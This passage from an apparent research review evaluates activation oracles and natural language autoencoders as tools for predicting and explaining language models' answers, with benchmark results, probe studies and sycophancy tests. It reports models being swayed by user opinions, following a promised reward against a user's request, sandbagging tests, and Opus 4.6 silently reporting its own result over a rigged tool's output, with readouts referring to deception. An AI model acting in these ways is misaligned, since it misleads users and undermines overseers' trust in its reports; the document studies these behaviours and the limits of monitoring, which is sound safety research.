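In another of their tests, the oracle only had to predict whether the target would answer A or B. The researchers used Scruples, a dataset of everyday moral disputes, and selected about 200 prompts on which a hint about the user's preference reliably changed the target's answer. They built a test set from 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without. Using the tokens immediately before the response, the oracle predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.

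In this set the target consistently chose A without the hint and B with it, so the oracle could have done well just by recovering the hint from the prompt. It apparently failed at that too, at least from those few tokens. The figure is rough because there were so few prompts.

AObench, the benchmark Bauer and colleagues released for activation oracles, includes related tasks. In its MMLU Prediction task, the target is partway through reasoning about a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The oracle has to predict the answer the target would give if it were forced to answer at that point.

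The Number Prediction task is a response to the repeated 10s and 12s, but it tests something easier. As Bauer and colleagues describe it, the oracle is given activations from an equation and has to name the numbers involved in it. A good score would show that the oracle can recover numbers from the text, but not that it can foresee a result.

AObench scores are adjusted so that guessing gives 0. Averaged over the benchmark's eleven tasks, the original training recipe scored 0.244 and the improved one 0.435. Bauer and colleagues report that scores rose on most tasks and that no single task accounted for the gain. The average is weak evidence about forced answers, because it also covers tasks as different as guessing secret words and avoiding vague replies.

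Readers can often predict the answer from half-finished reasoning, so the forced-answer task needs a text-only baseline. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same objective but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once and do not consider it strong evidence. If the result held up, someone who had the text would not need an oracle to predict the answer, though an oracle could still help show which activations contain it.

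*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a more favourable result. The oracle had access only to the user's prompt and answered multiple-choice questions about the response the target would write. For "Tell me a dad joke", the options were that the response would open with a greeting, a clarifying question or the joke's setup. The researchers sampled real responses from the target to get the answer key. Activation oracles did better than every other method, including the observer that beat them at detecting unwanted behaviour. They scored 0.67 to 0.78 across the categories of question, compared with 0.31 to 0.57 for an observer built from a different model.

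This ability is useful but may not depend on reading a plan. An oracle, usually a copy of its target, could recover the prompt and consider how it would respond itself. The questions also concern the manner of a response, such as its format or how much it hedges, which depends largely on the model's habits and is therefore much easier to predict than the result of a calculation.

### Mathematics without written reasoning

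Researchers have also tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can reveal the answer a model is about to give. The test was informal and has not been peer reviewed, but the NLAs' descriptions were graded in unusual detail. It used the publicly released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, with about 900 problems from mathematics competitions, roughly 600 from American middle schools and 300 from Hungarian high schools. Each model saw ten examples and five copies of the problem, then had to answer immediately. The NLA described the activation at the last token before the answer.

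Because the models wrote no reasoning, the eventual answer and the forced answer are the same here. Without reasoning, Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%, so the analysis focuses on the 123 easiest, of which each model solved 45.

Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded every readout, and the median grade counted. For the output, they distinguished a readout that mentioned the model's answer somewhere from one that singled it out, so that a reader could tell with reasonable confidence what the answer would be. They also graded whether the readout indicated a method and intermediate values, whether these formed a coherent line of reasoning, and whether it identified the mistake behind a wrong answer. These are the results for the easiest problems:

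| Content of the readout | Gemma, 45 right | Gemma, 78 wrong | Llama, 45 right | Llama, 78 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's output | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out the output | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least hints at reasoning that could lead to the output | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Has a recognisable line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |
| At least hints at a mistake that could explain the output | – | 6% | – | 3% |
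| Identifies such a mistake with reasonable confidence | – | 0% | – | 0% |

The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B did much worse than the other two.

These NLAs mention the answer more often than they single it out, partly because their readouts tend to end with a list of possible next tokens. In one problem, a customer had a dollar to spend on cans of soup at 24 cents each. Gemma answered that the customer could buy 4, and its readout included both "4" and "41". For the slope of a line through two points, the readout contained the right formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer 2, but it also included 1.5. When a readout lists half a dozen small numbers, one of them will sometimes match the answer by luck, so the figures for singling out an answer are better evidence than the figures for mentioning it.

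When Gemma was wrong, its readouts mentioned its wrong answer 47% of the time and the correct answer 24% of the time. For Llama, the figures were 38% and 10%. A verbalizer that simply recovered the problem and solved it should have mentioned the correct answer more often than the wrong one. This is some evidence that the readouts tracked the target model's answer rather than the verbalizer's own solution, though a verbalizer copied from the target might make the same mistakes when solving the problem.

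One readout seemed to explain a very strange wrong answer from Gemma, but it added little that an informed reader could not have supplied. The problem asked for the smallest positive integer *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, meaning not prime. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The readout described a question about composite numbers "with Carmichael properties", and 561 is the smallest Carmichael number, a composite that passes a common test for primes. However, Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without the readout. In the full set of problems, only two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers had a readout that identified a likely mistake with reasonable confidence.

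The grades for method and values often differed. Gemma correctly gave the number of diagonals of an octagon as 20, and its readout contained the general formula, n(n − 3)/2, but no intermediate values. In another problem, 12 scouts and 3 leaders each needed three bottles of water. The readout contained the intermediate value 15 and the answer 45, but no method more specific than arithmetic. Neither readout shows how Gemma reached its answer. In the octagon problem, it might have recalled both the answer and the formula without using the formula.

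The grades are less reliable for some of these categories. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the five graders reached 0.99 for the output, 0.73 for the method, 0.59 for the values and 0.52 for the mistake. Graders can agree much more easily on whether a readout contains the number 45 than on whether it hints at an error.

These NLAs may also be too coarse to capture particular numbers. The researchers changed the price in the soup problem and compared each NLA's reconstruction with a fixed guess, the average activation across all the prices. For all three models, the fixed guess was closer to the actual activation. Gemma's NLA captured some of the differences that the price made, but its errors were larger than those differences.

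The researchers also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B on the problems. Its descriptions were cleaner than those of the NLAs and more often stated an answer clearly. However, when the oracle received activations from the text of the problem, it wrote neat solutions that ended in the correct answer. It seemed to do this just as often when the target had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle would therefore look excellent if it were marked against the correct answer, even though many of its solutions were false descriptions of what the target was doing.

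### A change of language

The most favourable case involves the early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts with switches to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched the readouts along each for references to languages. References to the reply's language appeared persistently well before the first word in that language, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

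A correct prediction is much stronger evidence here than in the joke example, because an English prompt gives a reader little reason to expect a reply in Korean. The Russian transcript did contain a possible clue, the word "vodka", but the readouts referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model also still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so its choice of language apparently did not depend on that word.

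The researchers chose these transcripts because the model had switched languages in them, so the transcripts can show that a warning came before the switch but not how often such warnings are false. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one transcript in 1,000 switches language, and that the readouts always name the new language in advance but also name a foreign language in 2% of the transcripts that stay in English. Out of 100,000 transcripts, 100 would give a true warning and 1,998 a false one, so fewer than 5% of warnings would precede a switch.

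The near absence of other languages shows that the NLA was not naming languages at random. Researchers can't use it to estimate the false-alarm rate, though, because it comes from the same five transcripts. To measure that rate, they would have to run the NLA on an unselected sample of prompts given to the same version of the model and count how often it names a language that never appears.

The case also differs from arithmetic. If the model represents the user's first language over a long stretch of text, the readout can draw on many activations, and even an imprecise description is enough to predict the reply. The result of a calculation may exist only briefly, and the readout has to get it exactly right.

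### When does the answer exist?

A readout can reveal the target model's answer only after the model has computed it, which sometimes happens early. When Opus 4.6 ignored the rigged tool's result and answered 491, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the readouts with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was processing the problem, and they influenced its final answer more than the tool's result did.

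In another of their examples, the readouts did not predict the answer. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one, but readouts from before the answer described it as weighing odd and even responses without having settled on either. The readouts were still accurate if the model had not yet settled on an answer at that point.

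The same uncertainty affects the mathematics test, where the NLAs read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. At that layer, probes predicted the first token of Gemma's answer no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. At the last layer, the probes were right about 80% of the time. They had little training data, so these results only hint that Gemma's answer was often not yet settled at the layer the NLAs described. Gemma also writes numbers one digit at a time, so only the first digit needed to be settled at that point.

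Most of the evidence on when answers form comes from probes, and the findings at first seem to conflict. In a workshop paper, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report that models often have an answer before they begin to reason. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the activation at the colon to predict the answer the model would give after reasoning. For each model and task, the researchers trained the probe on 500 examples and tested it on another 500.

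For questions about whether a statement contains an anachronism and whether a social interaction is acceptable, the probes' AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. Gemma 2 2B was right about anachronisms only 77% of the time, but the probe predicted its answers, including the wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.997, so the probes were not simply detecting the correct answer. For questions about sports, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.96. It was lowest for logical deduction, between 0.69 and 0.88, which was also the task on which reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65% of the logic problems right without reasoning and 90% with it.

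A model's early answer can still change. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each combination of model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. They then inserted flawed reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probes had been almost perfect, this changed more than half of the answers for every model. So a readout could match the early answer and still fail to predict the final one.

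Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern with arithmetic in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. The model solves problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" in written steps. They trained a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 examples for training and 2,000 for testing. If a value could not be decoded even with the best probe before the reasoning began, the model had probably not worked it out yet.

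In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe found the final answer before the reasoning began in only 17% to 36% of cases, depending on the type of problem. All the answers were single digits, so uniform guessing would be right about 10% of the time. During the reasoning, accuracy rose to at least 95%. In the example above, accuracy for the value of A reached 90% only in the last equation, which states it. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern on this type of problem. The study is peer reviewed, but it used only linear probes, which could miss a value that a model represents in a more complicated form.

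The two findings are compatible if models settle easy questions early and work out harder ones as they write. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) report this difference within the same models in their preprint *Reasoning Theater*. They tested much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and compared probes with forced answers and with a monitor that read the written reasoning. On easy MMLU questions that mostly require recall, the final answer was present in the activations long before the monitor could identify it. On difficult graduate-level science questions, the models appeared to reason their way to an answer.

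Boppana and colleagues also tried stopping the reasoning once a probe indicated that the model had its answer. This cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and up to 30% on the science questions, with about the same accuracy. A verbalizer that reads activations halfway through a response will therefore often find an answer on MMLU questions and much less often on the harder science questions. If it does worse on the science questions, that may be as much because the target model has not yet reached an answer as because the verbalizer lacks skill.

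### Measuring commitment

To score such readouts fairly, researchers need to know when the target model settled on its answer. They can't learn this from the answer itself, which comes only at the end. Restarting the model from an earlier point doesn't help either if it always picks its most probable next token, because it will write the same text and reach the same answer every time, even from a point where it was still undecided.

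Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, a preprint, propose a measure that avoids this problem. At each token before the answer appears, they calculate how probable it is that the model would continue at once with a phrase meaning "yes", and do the same for "no". The measure is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities:

δ = log P(yes phrases) − log P(no phrases)

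If δ is 0, the two answers are equally likely. Counting only these two options, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−δ)), so a δ of 2 means 88% for "yes" and a δ of −2 means 88% for "no". δ works like a forced answer with a degree of confidence, and it needs no trained probe.

The commitment point is the first token at which the model favours its eventual answer with a δ of magnitude 2 or more and after which it never favours the other answer. The lead is the number of tokens from that point to the first token at which a reader could tell the answer. In the basic test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, in a five-line reply that ended with a verdict. A reader could tell the verdict after about 43 tokens on average, and the model had committed to it about 17 tokens earlier. Across four versions of the test, with 64 to 96 problems in each, the average lead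 was between 17 and 31 tokens, though it was shorter in a stricter repetition.

The measure follows the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. In the version where the model had to compare two sums, it was right 84% of the time, but the answer it favoured just before the verdict always matched the verdict. In eight cases it had committed to a wrong answer, on average about 19 tokens before the verdict. A readout that named the correct answer at that point would have been wrong about which answer the model favoured.

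Zhang and colleagues don't claim that δ measures everything the model believes. The value of δ depends on which phrases count as "yes" and "no", and researchers can locate the commitment point only after they know the final answer. The main tests used one small model, rigid templates and no randomness in the choice of tokens. Early commitment also doesn't prove that the text written afterwards had no effect on the answer.

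Even so, δ would help to separate the verbalizer's errors from cases where the target has not settled on an answer. Where δ is near 0, the best readout would describe the target as undecided, and a confident prediction would be a guess even if it later came true. After the commitment point, a readout that names the wrong answer is much more clearly an error. A four-option version of δ could show where the target has settled on an answer in AObench's forced-answer task. The arithmetic test with the repeated 10s would be harder to adapt because the answer can be any number, so there is no short list of phrases to compare.

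## Can they say why the model chose as it did?

An auditor who knows what a model will answer may still need to know why. If a user mentions a preference for option C and the model picks C, it may have done so because of the user's preference, or it might have picked C anyway. The transcript already contains the preference and the answer, so a readout that only repeats them adds nothing. A useful readout would have to show whether the preference changed the answer, which the transcript does not.

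### Running the question twice

To test whether an influence in the prompt swayed the model, researchers ask it the same question with and without that influence. They count the model as swayed if its answer changes to the one the influence favours. The flip label records this result. For example, if the user recommends C, a model that answers B without the recommendation and C with it counts as swayed. A model that answers C both times doesn't, and neither does one that moves from B to D, because a recommendation of C doesn't readily explain D.

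The verbalizer receives activations only from the run with the influence. If it had both runs, it could compare the two answers. With one run, it has to work out what the model would have answered if the user had expressed no preference, and the activations may not contain that information. They might if the model represents its own preference for B alongside the user's preference for C, but a model could also go straight from the user's preference to answering C without representing B.

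A flip can also happen by chance, because any extra text in the prompt may change the answer of a model that is close to undecided. With four options, a random switch will land on the option the user recommended one time in three. In their test with the misleading mark, Bazzani and Mossing reduced this problem by sampling Qwen3-8B's answer five times with the mark and five times without. They dropped any question on which fewer than four of the five answers agreed.

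Their prompt shows Qwen 30 MMLU questions with the correct option marked, which gives it a reason to follow the mark, and then one question with a wrong option marked. Qwen counts as influenced if it picks the marked option but answers correctly without the mark. It counts as not influenced if it gives the same wrong answer both times. The final set has 438 questions of each type, matched for difficulty. Qwen is wrong in every case, so a judge cannot identify the influenced cases by looking for errors.

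Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar-looking test that is much easier to pass by text inversion. Their test marks one option in each of about 30 questions, either always a correct one or always a wrong one, and the readout has to indicate which. The answer is a fact about the text, whereas the flip label depends on what the model would have done with a different text.

Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs improved on the flip-label test during the first 100 training steps. Another 400 steps didn't help, and neither did giving the NLAs activations from more layers and positions, although those changes raised the scores on most of their other tests. One explanation they suggest is that activations carry little information about what the model would otherwise have done.

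### How well could a perfect reader score?

Even a verbalizer that detects influence perfectly can score badly against a flip label. In an invented example, a user's opinion affects the model in 50 of 100 runs and changes the answer in 20 of them. In the other 30, the effect is too weak to change the answer, or it pushes the model towards an answer it would have given anyway. A perfect verbalizer reports influence in all 50 affected runs and no others. Those reports cover all 20 flips, but the other 30 count as false alarms under the label, so the verbalizer's precision, the share of its positive reports that the label confirms, is 40%.

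To calculate the AUC, we compare each of the 20 flips with each of the 80 other runs. The detector ranks a flip above the 50 runs with no effect and ties it with the 30 runs where the effect didn't change the answer. A tie counts as half:

AUC = (50 + 30/2) / 80 = 0.81

If an influence has an effect in A of N runs and flips the answer in F of those A, a perfect yes-or-no detector of the effect predicts flips with an AUC of 1 − (A − F) / (2(N − F)). If the influence has an effect in every run, the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A verbalizer that also conveyed how strong the effect was could do better, because stronger effects presumably flip more answers. To reach 1.0, it would usually also have to convey how firmly the model held its original view.

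A suggestion can also influence a real model without changing its final answer. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave two models posts from Scruples, a dataset of everyday moral disputes, and suggested that the person who wrote each post was in the wrong. They then calculated how the suggestion changed the model's probabilities for each next token in a finished response. Because the response stays the same, this reveals effects that comparing final answers would miss.

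The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It also changed how the models framed their reasoning. In one of Gemma's responses, the researchers replaced certain activations with those from the run without the suggestion. Gemma was then more likely to describe the author as feeling guilt after an apology and less likely to describe them as suspicious. The models seldom acknowledged the suggestion. In 500 responses from each, the researchers found 4 acknowledgements by Gemma and 113 by the DeepSeek model, though their search may have missed some. If the suggestion changes the framing but not the verdict, the flip label records no influence, and a readout that correctly reports the influence counts as an error.

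### An audit of two NLAs

In a single-author 2026 blog post, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood applied the flip label to two publicly released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. The larger released NLAs did not fit on the available hardware. Sood designed the experiments, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, implemented and ran them.

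The questions came from two datasets. One is a sycophancy dataset whose 10,000 entries are variations on only 32 claims, such as that private firms have too much influence on language research. The other is GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international surveys, from which Sood sampled 200 questions per run. Sood kept only opinion questions, because a model that changes its answer to a question with a correct answer may have corrected a mistake.

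There were four influences, one for the sycophancy dataset and three for the survey questions. The last two columns show how often each one moved the model's answer to the favoured option:

| Influence | What the prompt adds | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion (sycophancy dataset) | A short biography of the user, who agrees or disagrees with the claim | 47% | 47% |
| Persona | A short biography of the user, who prefers one option | 19% | 7% |
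| Social proof | A statement that most people in a survey chose one option | 23% | 9% |
| Few-shot | Four other questions, all answered with the same letter | 12% | 6% |

The models always picked their most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause a flip. The NLA described the activation at the last token of the prompt that contained the influence. Sood then trained the same kind of simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the readouts to recover each of the direction of the influence, the model's answer and the flip label, and tested it on questions it had not seen.

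On the survey questions, the classifier recovered the model's answer with an AUC of at least 0.980, though it only had to distinguish the two most common answers. It recovered the direction of the influence with AUCs of 0.814 and 0.922 in the two cases with enough data. Its AUC was only 0.577 to 0.601 for whether the influence had changed the answer. The classifier scored about 0.5 when Sood randomly paired the readouts with outcomes from other trials.

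All of these readouts came from runs with an influence in the prompt, so an NLA that always correctly mentioned the influence would score 0.5 on the flip label. The readouts could therefore describe the influence accurately and still get low scores, but the scores suggest that the readouts reveal little about whether the influence worked.

The readouts may not even have added anything to the model's answer. A model can only count as swayed if it ends up with the favoured option, and it may rarely choose some options without a push, so the answer alone gives some clue to the label. Sood therefore trained a classifier on the answer alone, and also trained linear probes on the activations that the NLA had described. These are the AUCs for the flip label:

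| Basis for the prediction | Persona | Social proof |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Readout | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| Probe limited to one dimension | 0.490 | 0.765 |
| Probe | 0.683 | 0.859 |

In both cases, the readout did no better than the answer alone. For social proof, the probe did far better than the readout, and even a one-dimensional probe beat it easily. The activation therefore contained information related to the flip label that the classifier could not extract from the readout. For the persona influence, the probe's advantage was less than 0.1 and the one-dimensional probe was no better than chance, so the evidence that the NLA left something out is much weaker.

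The probe also had an advantage, as Sood acknowledges, because it was trained to predict this exact label. It may not have detected any record of the influence changing the answer. An influence is probably more likely to change a model's answer when that answer is already uncertain, so a probe could do well just by detecting the uncertainty. The classifier was at a disadvantage because it only counts words and word pairs, so it would miss a meaning that the NLA worded differently each time.

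On the sycophancy dataset, the readouts did much better, with AUCs between 0.829 and 0.920 for the flip label. Sood attributes this mainly to an easier dataset, which has only 32 claims, so even the claims held out from training share a lot of wording with the training claims. Sood also points to the higher flip rate, which does not itself raise an AUC but gives the classifier more flips to learn from. These explanations are reasonable, but the exception is large, and the failure on the survey questions may not extend to all kinds of influence.

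Sood also tried to predict the flip label from the text of the question alone. The readout did better in five of six runs, by 0.105 to 0.180, so it was usually more than a paraphrase of the question. The exception was Qwen with social proof, where the question alone reached 0.614 and the readout 0.577. The probe also had its biggest advantage there. On the sycophancy dataset, the readouts also beat the model's own written reasoning, but by less than 0.1.

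### Does training reward an explanation?

Sood's explanation for the gap is that the training objective never rewards an NLA for mentioning whether an influence worked. If this information helped the reconstructor, adding it to a readout should improve the reconstruction. Sood added a sentence to each of 200 readouts per NLA from the sycophancy dataset. The sentence was either a correct statement of whether the user's opinion had moved the model, the opposite statement, or an unrelated one. The true sentence gave no better reconstructions than the false one, and both gave worse reconstructions than the unrelated sentence.

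This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because reconstructors seem to be insensitive to single claims in general. In a draft paper, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether the reconstructor of one released NLA favoured the NLA's own description over a fluent rival with one claim changed to something false about the conversation. It favoured the original in 60.2% of 35 cases, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so its choices may have been no better than chance. When the rival described an activation from a different conversation, it favoured the original in all 320 comparisons. If plain facts about a conversation make so little difference, Sood's true sentence may have failed for reasons unrelated to influence.

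Another difficulty is that Sood ran the reconstruction test on the sycophancy dataset, where the readouts already predicted the flip label fairly well. The added sentence may therefore have repeated information they already contained. Sood concludes that no prompt or verbalizer should be able to recover the link under this training objective. This conclusion is too strong, because the same objective produced readouts that reached 0.829 or more on this dataset.

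### Can a judge recognise an explanation?

Many studies use a language model to judge readouts, and Sood tested one before relying on it. The judge saw 40 pairs of readouts, each with one from a swayed run and one from an unswayed run, and had to pick the swayed one. The model had given the same answer in both runs. The judge did very well when the swayed readout included a sentence, added by Sood, that named the influence. It did much worse when it had only a list of words that had been useful to the classifier, or no help at all.

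Sood then inserted a word into every swayed readout. The word appeared in none of the other readouts, so anyone who noticed it and knew that it marked the swayed ones could have scored 100%. The judge scored 43.0% on the Qwen readouts and 70.5% on the Gemma readouts, where guessing would give 50%. Sood stopped using the judge for the other experiments.

This was a harsh test because the judge saw only two readouts at a time. It might pick out an odd word in one of them, but it had no information linking that word to the swayed run. The classifier could learn the link from labelled examples. The test therefore shows that the judge could not use an unexplained signal, while its success with the added sentence suggests that it would recognise a plain statement of influence. A judge's failure to find anything in a set of readouts is still weak evidence that they contain nothing, because the signal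 might be a pattern that only labelled examples would reveal.

Bazzani and Mossing's test partly avoids this problem. With each readout, their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also gets 48 others labelled as influenced or not, so it can learn which expressions tend to go with influence in this NLA's readouts. But the judge might then score well just by learning that certain topics go with influence, as a classifier would, even if no readout contains an explanation.

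### Two sycophancy tests for activation oracles

Researchers can at least ask an activation oracle about the influence directly. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda did this with the 20 Scruples prompts on which their oracle had failed to predict whether Qwen3-32B would answer A or B. Half of the prompts contained the hint about the user's preference. On those prompts, the model's written reasoning supported the user's preferred answer without mentioning the user.

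The researchers asked the oracle, for example, whether the user had influenced the answer, giving it activations from the prompt, from the tokens just before the response, and from every fifth token of the reasoning. The oracle showed little signal at most of these positions. Its AUC was 0.60 when it had activations from the model's whole turn. A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, so it would probably do worse on new examples.

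The ceiling from the invented example does not apply here, because every hint in this set came with a flip. An oracle could have scored 1.0 just by recovering the hint. The score of 0.60 is poor by comparison, but it is also imprecise because it comes from only 20 prompts. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.60 from ten cases of each kind has a standard error of about 0.13, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.35 and 0.85.

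Bauer and colleagues reply that near-chance results like these are largely due to a bad cutoff. In their own sycophancy test, also based on Scruples, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50 because it tended to answer "No", although its AUC was 0.83. This is a good reason to distrust accuracy, but it does not obviously answer Jakkli and colleagues, whose 0.60 is already an AUC. An AUC depends only on how the oracle ranks the cases, so a general tendency to answer "No" should not lower it.

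The reply could still apply if the 0.60 was calculated from the oracle's answers alone, without the probabilities behind them. Scored this way, an oracle that always answers "No" ties every pair of cases and gets 0.5, however well its probabilities would have ranked them. Otherwise, the difference more likely comes from the choice of prompts, questions and activations, or from chance. The two results may not conflict, since 0.83 lies within the plausible range for the smaller test.

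Even a high AUC would need to be compared with a text-only baseline, because an oracle could score well just by recovering the user's preference and checking whether the answer agreed with it.

### The wording of the question

An oracle's answer also depends on how the researcher phrases the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned several stages of their Opus 4.6 verbalizer to answer questions, then tested them on adapted versions of their NLA tests. One test concerned hints in multiple-choice questions, and another, Safety Sandbagging, concerned answers that a model might have given out of ethical concern. Simple rewordings of the questions raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. In Safety Sandbagging, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had answered out of ethical concern.

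The second, leading question is easier to answer because it contains the explanation. An oracle can agree with that explanation, or infer from a dangerous topic that ethical concern is likely. With the open question, the oracle has to find the explanation itself. A better score on the leading question could therefore mean that the wording helped the oracle either express what it had read or guess. Asking the same leading question of a model that has only the text could help tell which.

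The oracle can also invent answers to open questions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but unrelated story about how users choose memorable brand names. They think such inventions are harder to recognise than an NLA's, because the oracle can build a false answer around the question. They also give more weight to unprompted explanations. If an NLA mentions ethical concern without being asked about it, at least the researcher's question did not suggest it.

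Bauer and colleagues found that AUC varies much less with phrasing than accuracy does, so some of the effect of wording may be a change in how likely the oracle is to output "Yes". AUC can't be used this way for open questions, which have no "Yes" to rank. If two methods differ by a few points on a question about motives, researchers need to try several wordings before treating the difference as real.

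### Causes that nobody planted

Hints and stated opinions are convenient because the researchers know what to remove from the prompt, but most behaviour has causes that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system called CHIVE to find such causes. Its AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, mostly to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to see what makes the behaviour stop.

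In one case, Gemma 3 27B wrote that the call `randomNum(10, 2)` in a user's program returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names apparently caused the mistake.

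This extends the flip label from a single answer to the rate of a behaviour. An edit counts as effective if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points and ineffective if it changes it by at most 15. The ineffective edits are not obviously irrelevant, because the agent thought them worth trying. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted from the transcript which edits were effective. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (which breaks an activation down into features with short labels).

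None of these tools improved the predictions for either target model. In a check with 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, the researchers varied how often Opus could consult a tool and how many tokens it could examine. Compared with using the transcript alone, adding a tool changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

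The tools' outputs sometimes corrected Opus's predictions, for example by revealing an association the model had memorised, and sometimes misled Opus. They almost always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. However, a language model found an explicit statement in the NLA's readouts that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the effective edits. This matches Sood's finding on the survey questions, but here with a larger NLA and a much wider range of behaviour.

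The result is limited because Opus already predicts well from text alone, which leaves less room for improvement, and some effects of an edit may be impossible to predict without trying it. The researchers also could not let Opus intervene on the model, since that would come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a verbalizer for these cases, because anyone with access to the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. They treat the test as a stand-in for harder questions that no edit can settle, and a verbalizer that fails the test is less likely to succeed on those questions.

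### One answer, several motives

Comparing two runs can show that something in a prompt made a difference, as when a promised reward led Opus 4.6 to give even numbers to a user who had asked for an odd one. It often can't show what motive, if any, the model had. For example, when the rigged tool returned 492 instead of 491, Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. Its system prompt said the tool's output was hidden from the user for security reasons, but also instructed it to report results accurately.

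The reply fits several explanations. Opus might have overlooked the tool's result, or it might have trusted its own arithmetic more. It might also have meant to spare the user a confusing detail, or to hide the tool's failure. A flip label would not distinguish between these explanations, because the model would presumably also have answered 491 if the tool had worked correctly.

The readouts supported the second explanation, since they mentioned 491 before the tool had returned anything. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone. That seems reasonable, but the absence of earlier references is weak evidence because an NLA can omit things in the activation.

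The attribution graphs then showed that a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's output and contributed to the answer, though less than the model's own earlier calculation did. This rules out the possibility that the model failed to process the tool's result, and it explains why the model wrote 491 instead of 492. It doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the discrepancy, which is what would worry an auditor.

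The readouts' explanation was also easy to guess. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, without giving the cause, and asked each ten times for its five best hypotheses. In all 20 attempts, the first hypothesis was that the model had worked out the answer itself and trusted that answer over the tool's. The readouts may still have reflected the real cause, but the attribution graphs are much better evidence for it because they trace which internal features contributed to the answer.

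Researchers could investigate the silence by changing the system prompt to tell the model that the user can see the tool's output. If the model then mentioned the 492, its silence in the original case probably depended on the output being hidden. The test would not show whether the model had meant to mislead the user or had followed what it took to be a security rule.

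## Can the model's written reasoning serve as the answer key?

A reply such as "C" or "491" gives researchers very little to compare with a readout. Many models write hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace looks like a much better answer key because it contains methods, intermediate results and revisions. Researchers can take activations partway through the trace and compare the readout with what the model writes after that point. Another language model can grade the readouts, so researchers can check thousands of them.

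A trace shows some of what a model does and also contains the model's explanations for it. When a model writes "Wait, I dropped a minus sign" and redoes a line, anyone can see that it went back, but the reason it gives is its own account of itself and could be wrong.

### Questions about the part not yet written

Bauer and colleagues used traces to train their oracles as well as to test them. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a complete trace from the target model and had it choose where to split the trace, then write a question about the later part. The answer was not supposed to be evident from the earlier text, but it had to be something the activations there could plausibly contain. In an invented example, a model finds the area of a triangle with one formula and then checks it with another. A question about the second formula would qualify if the earlier text gave no hint of it.

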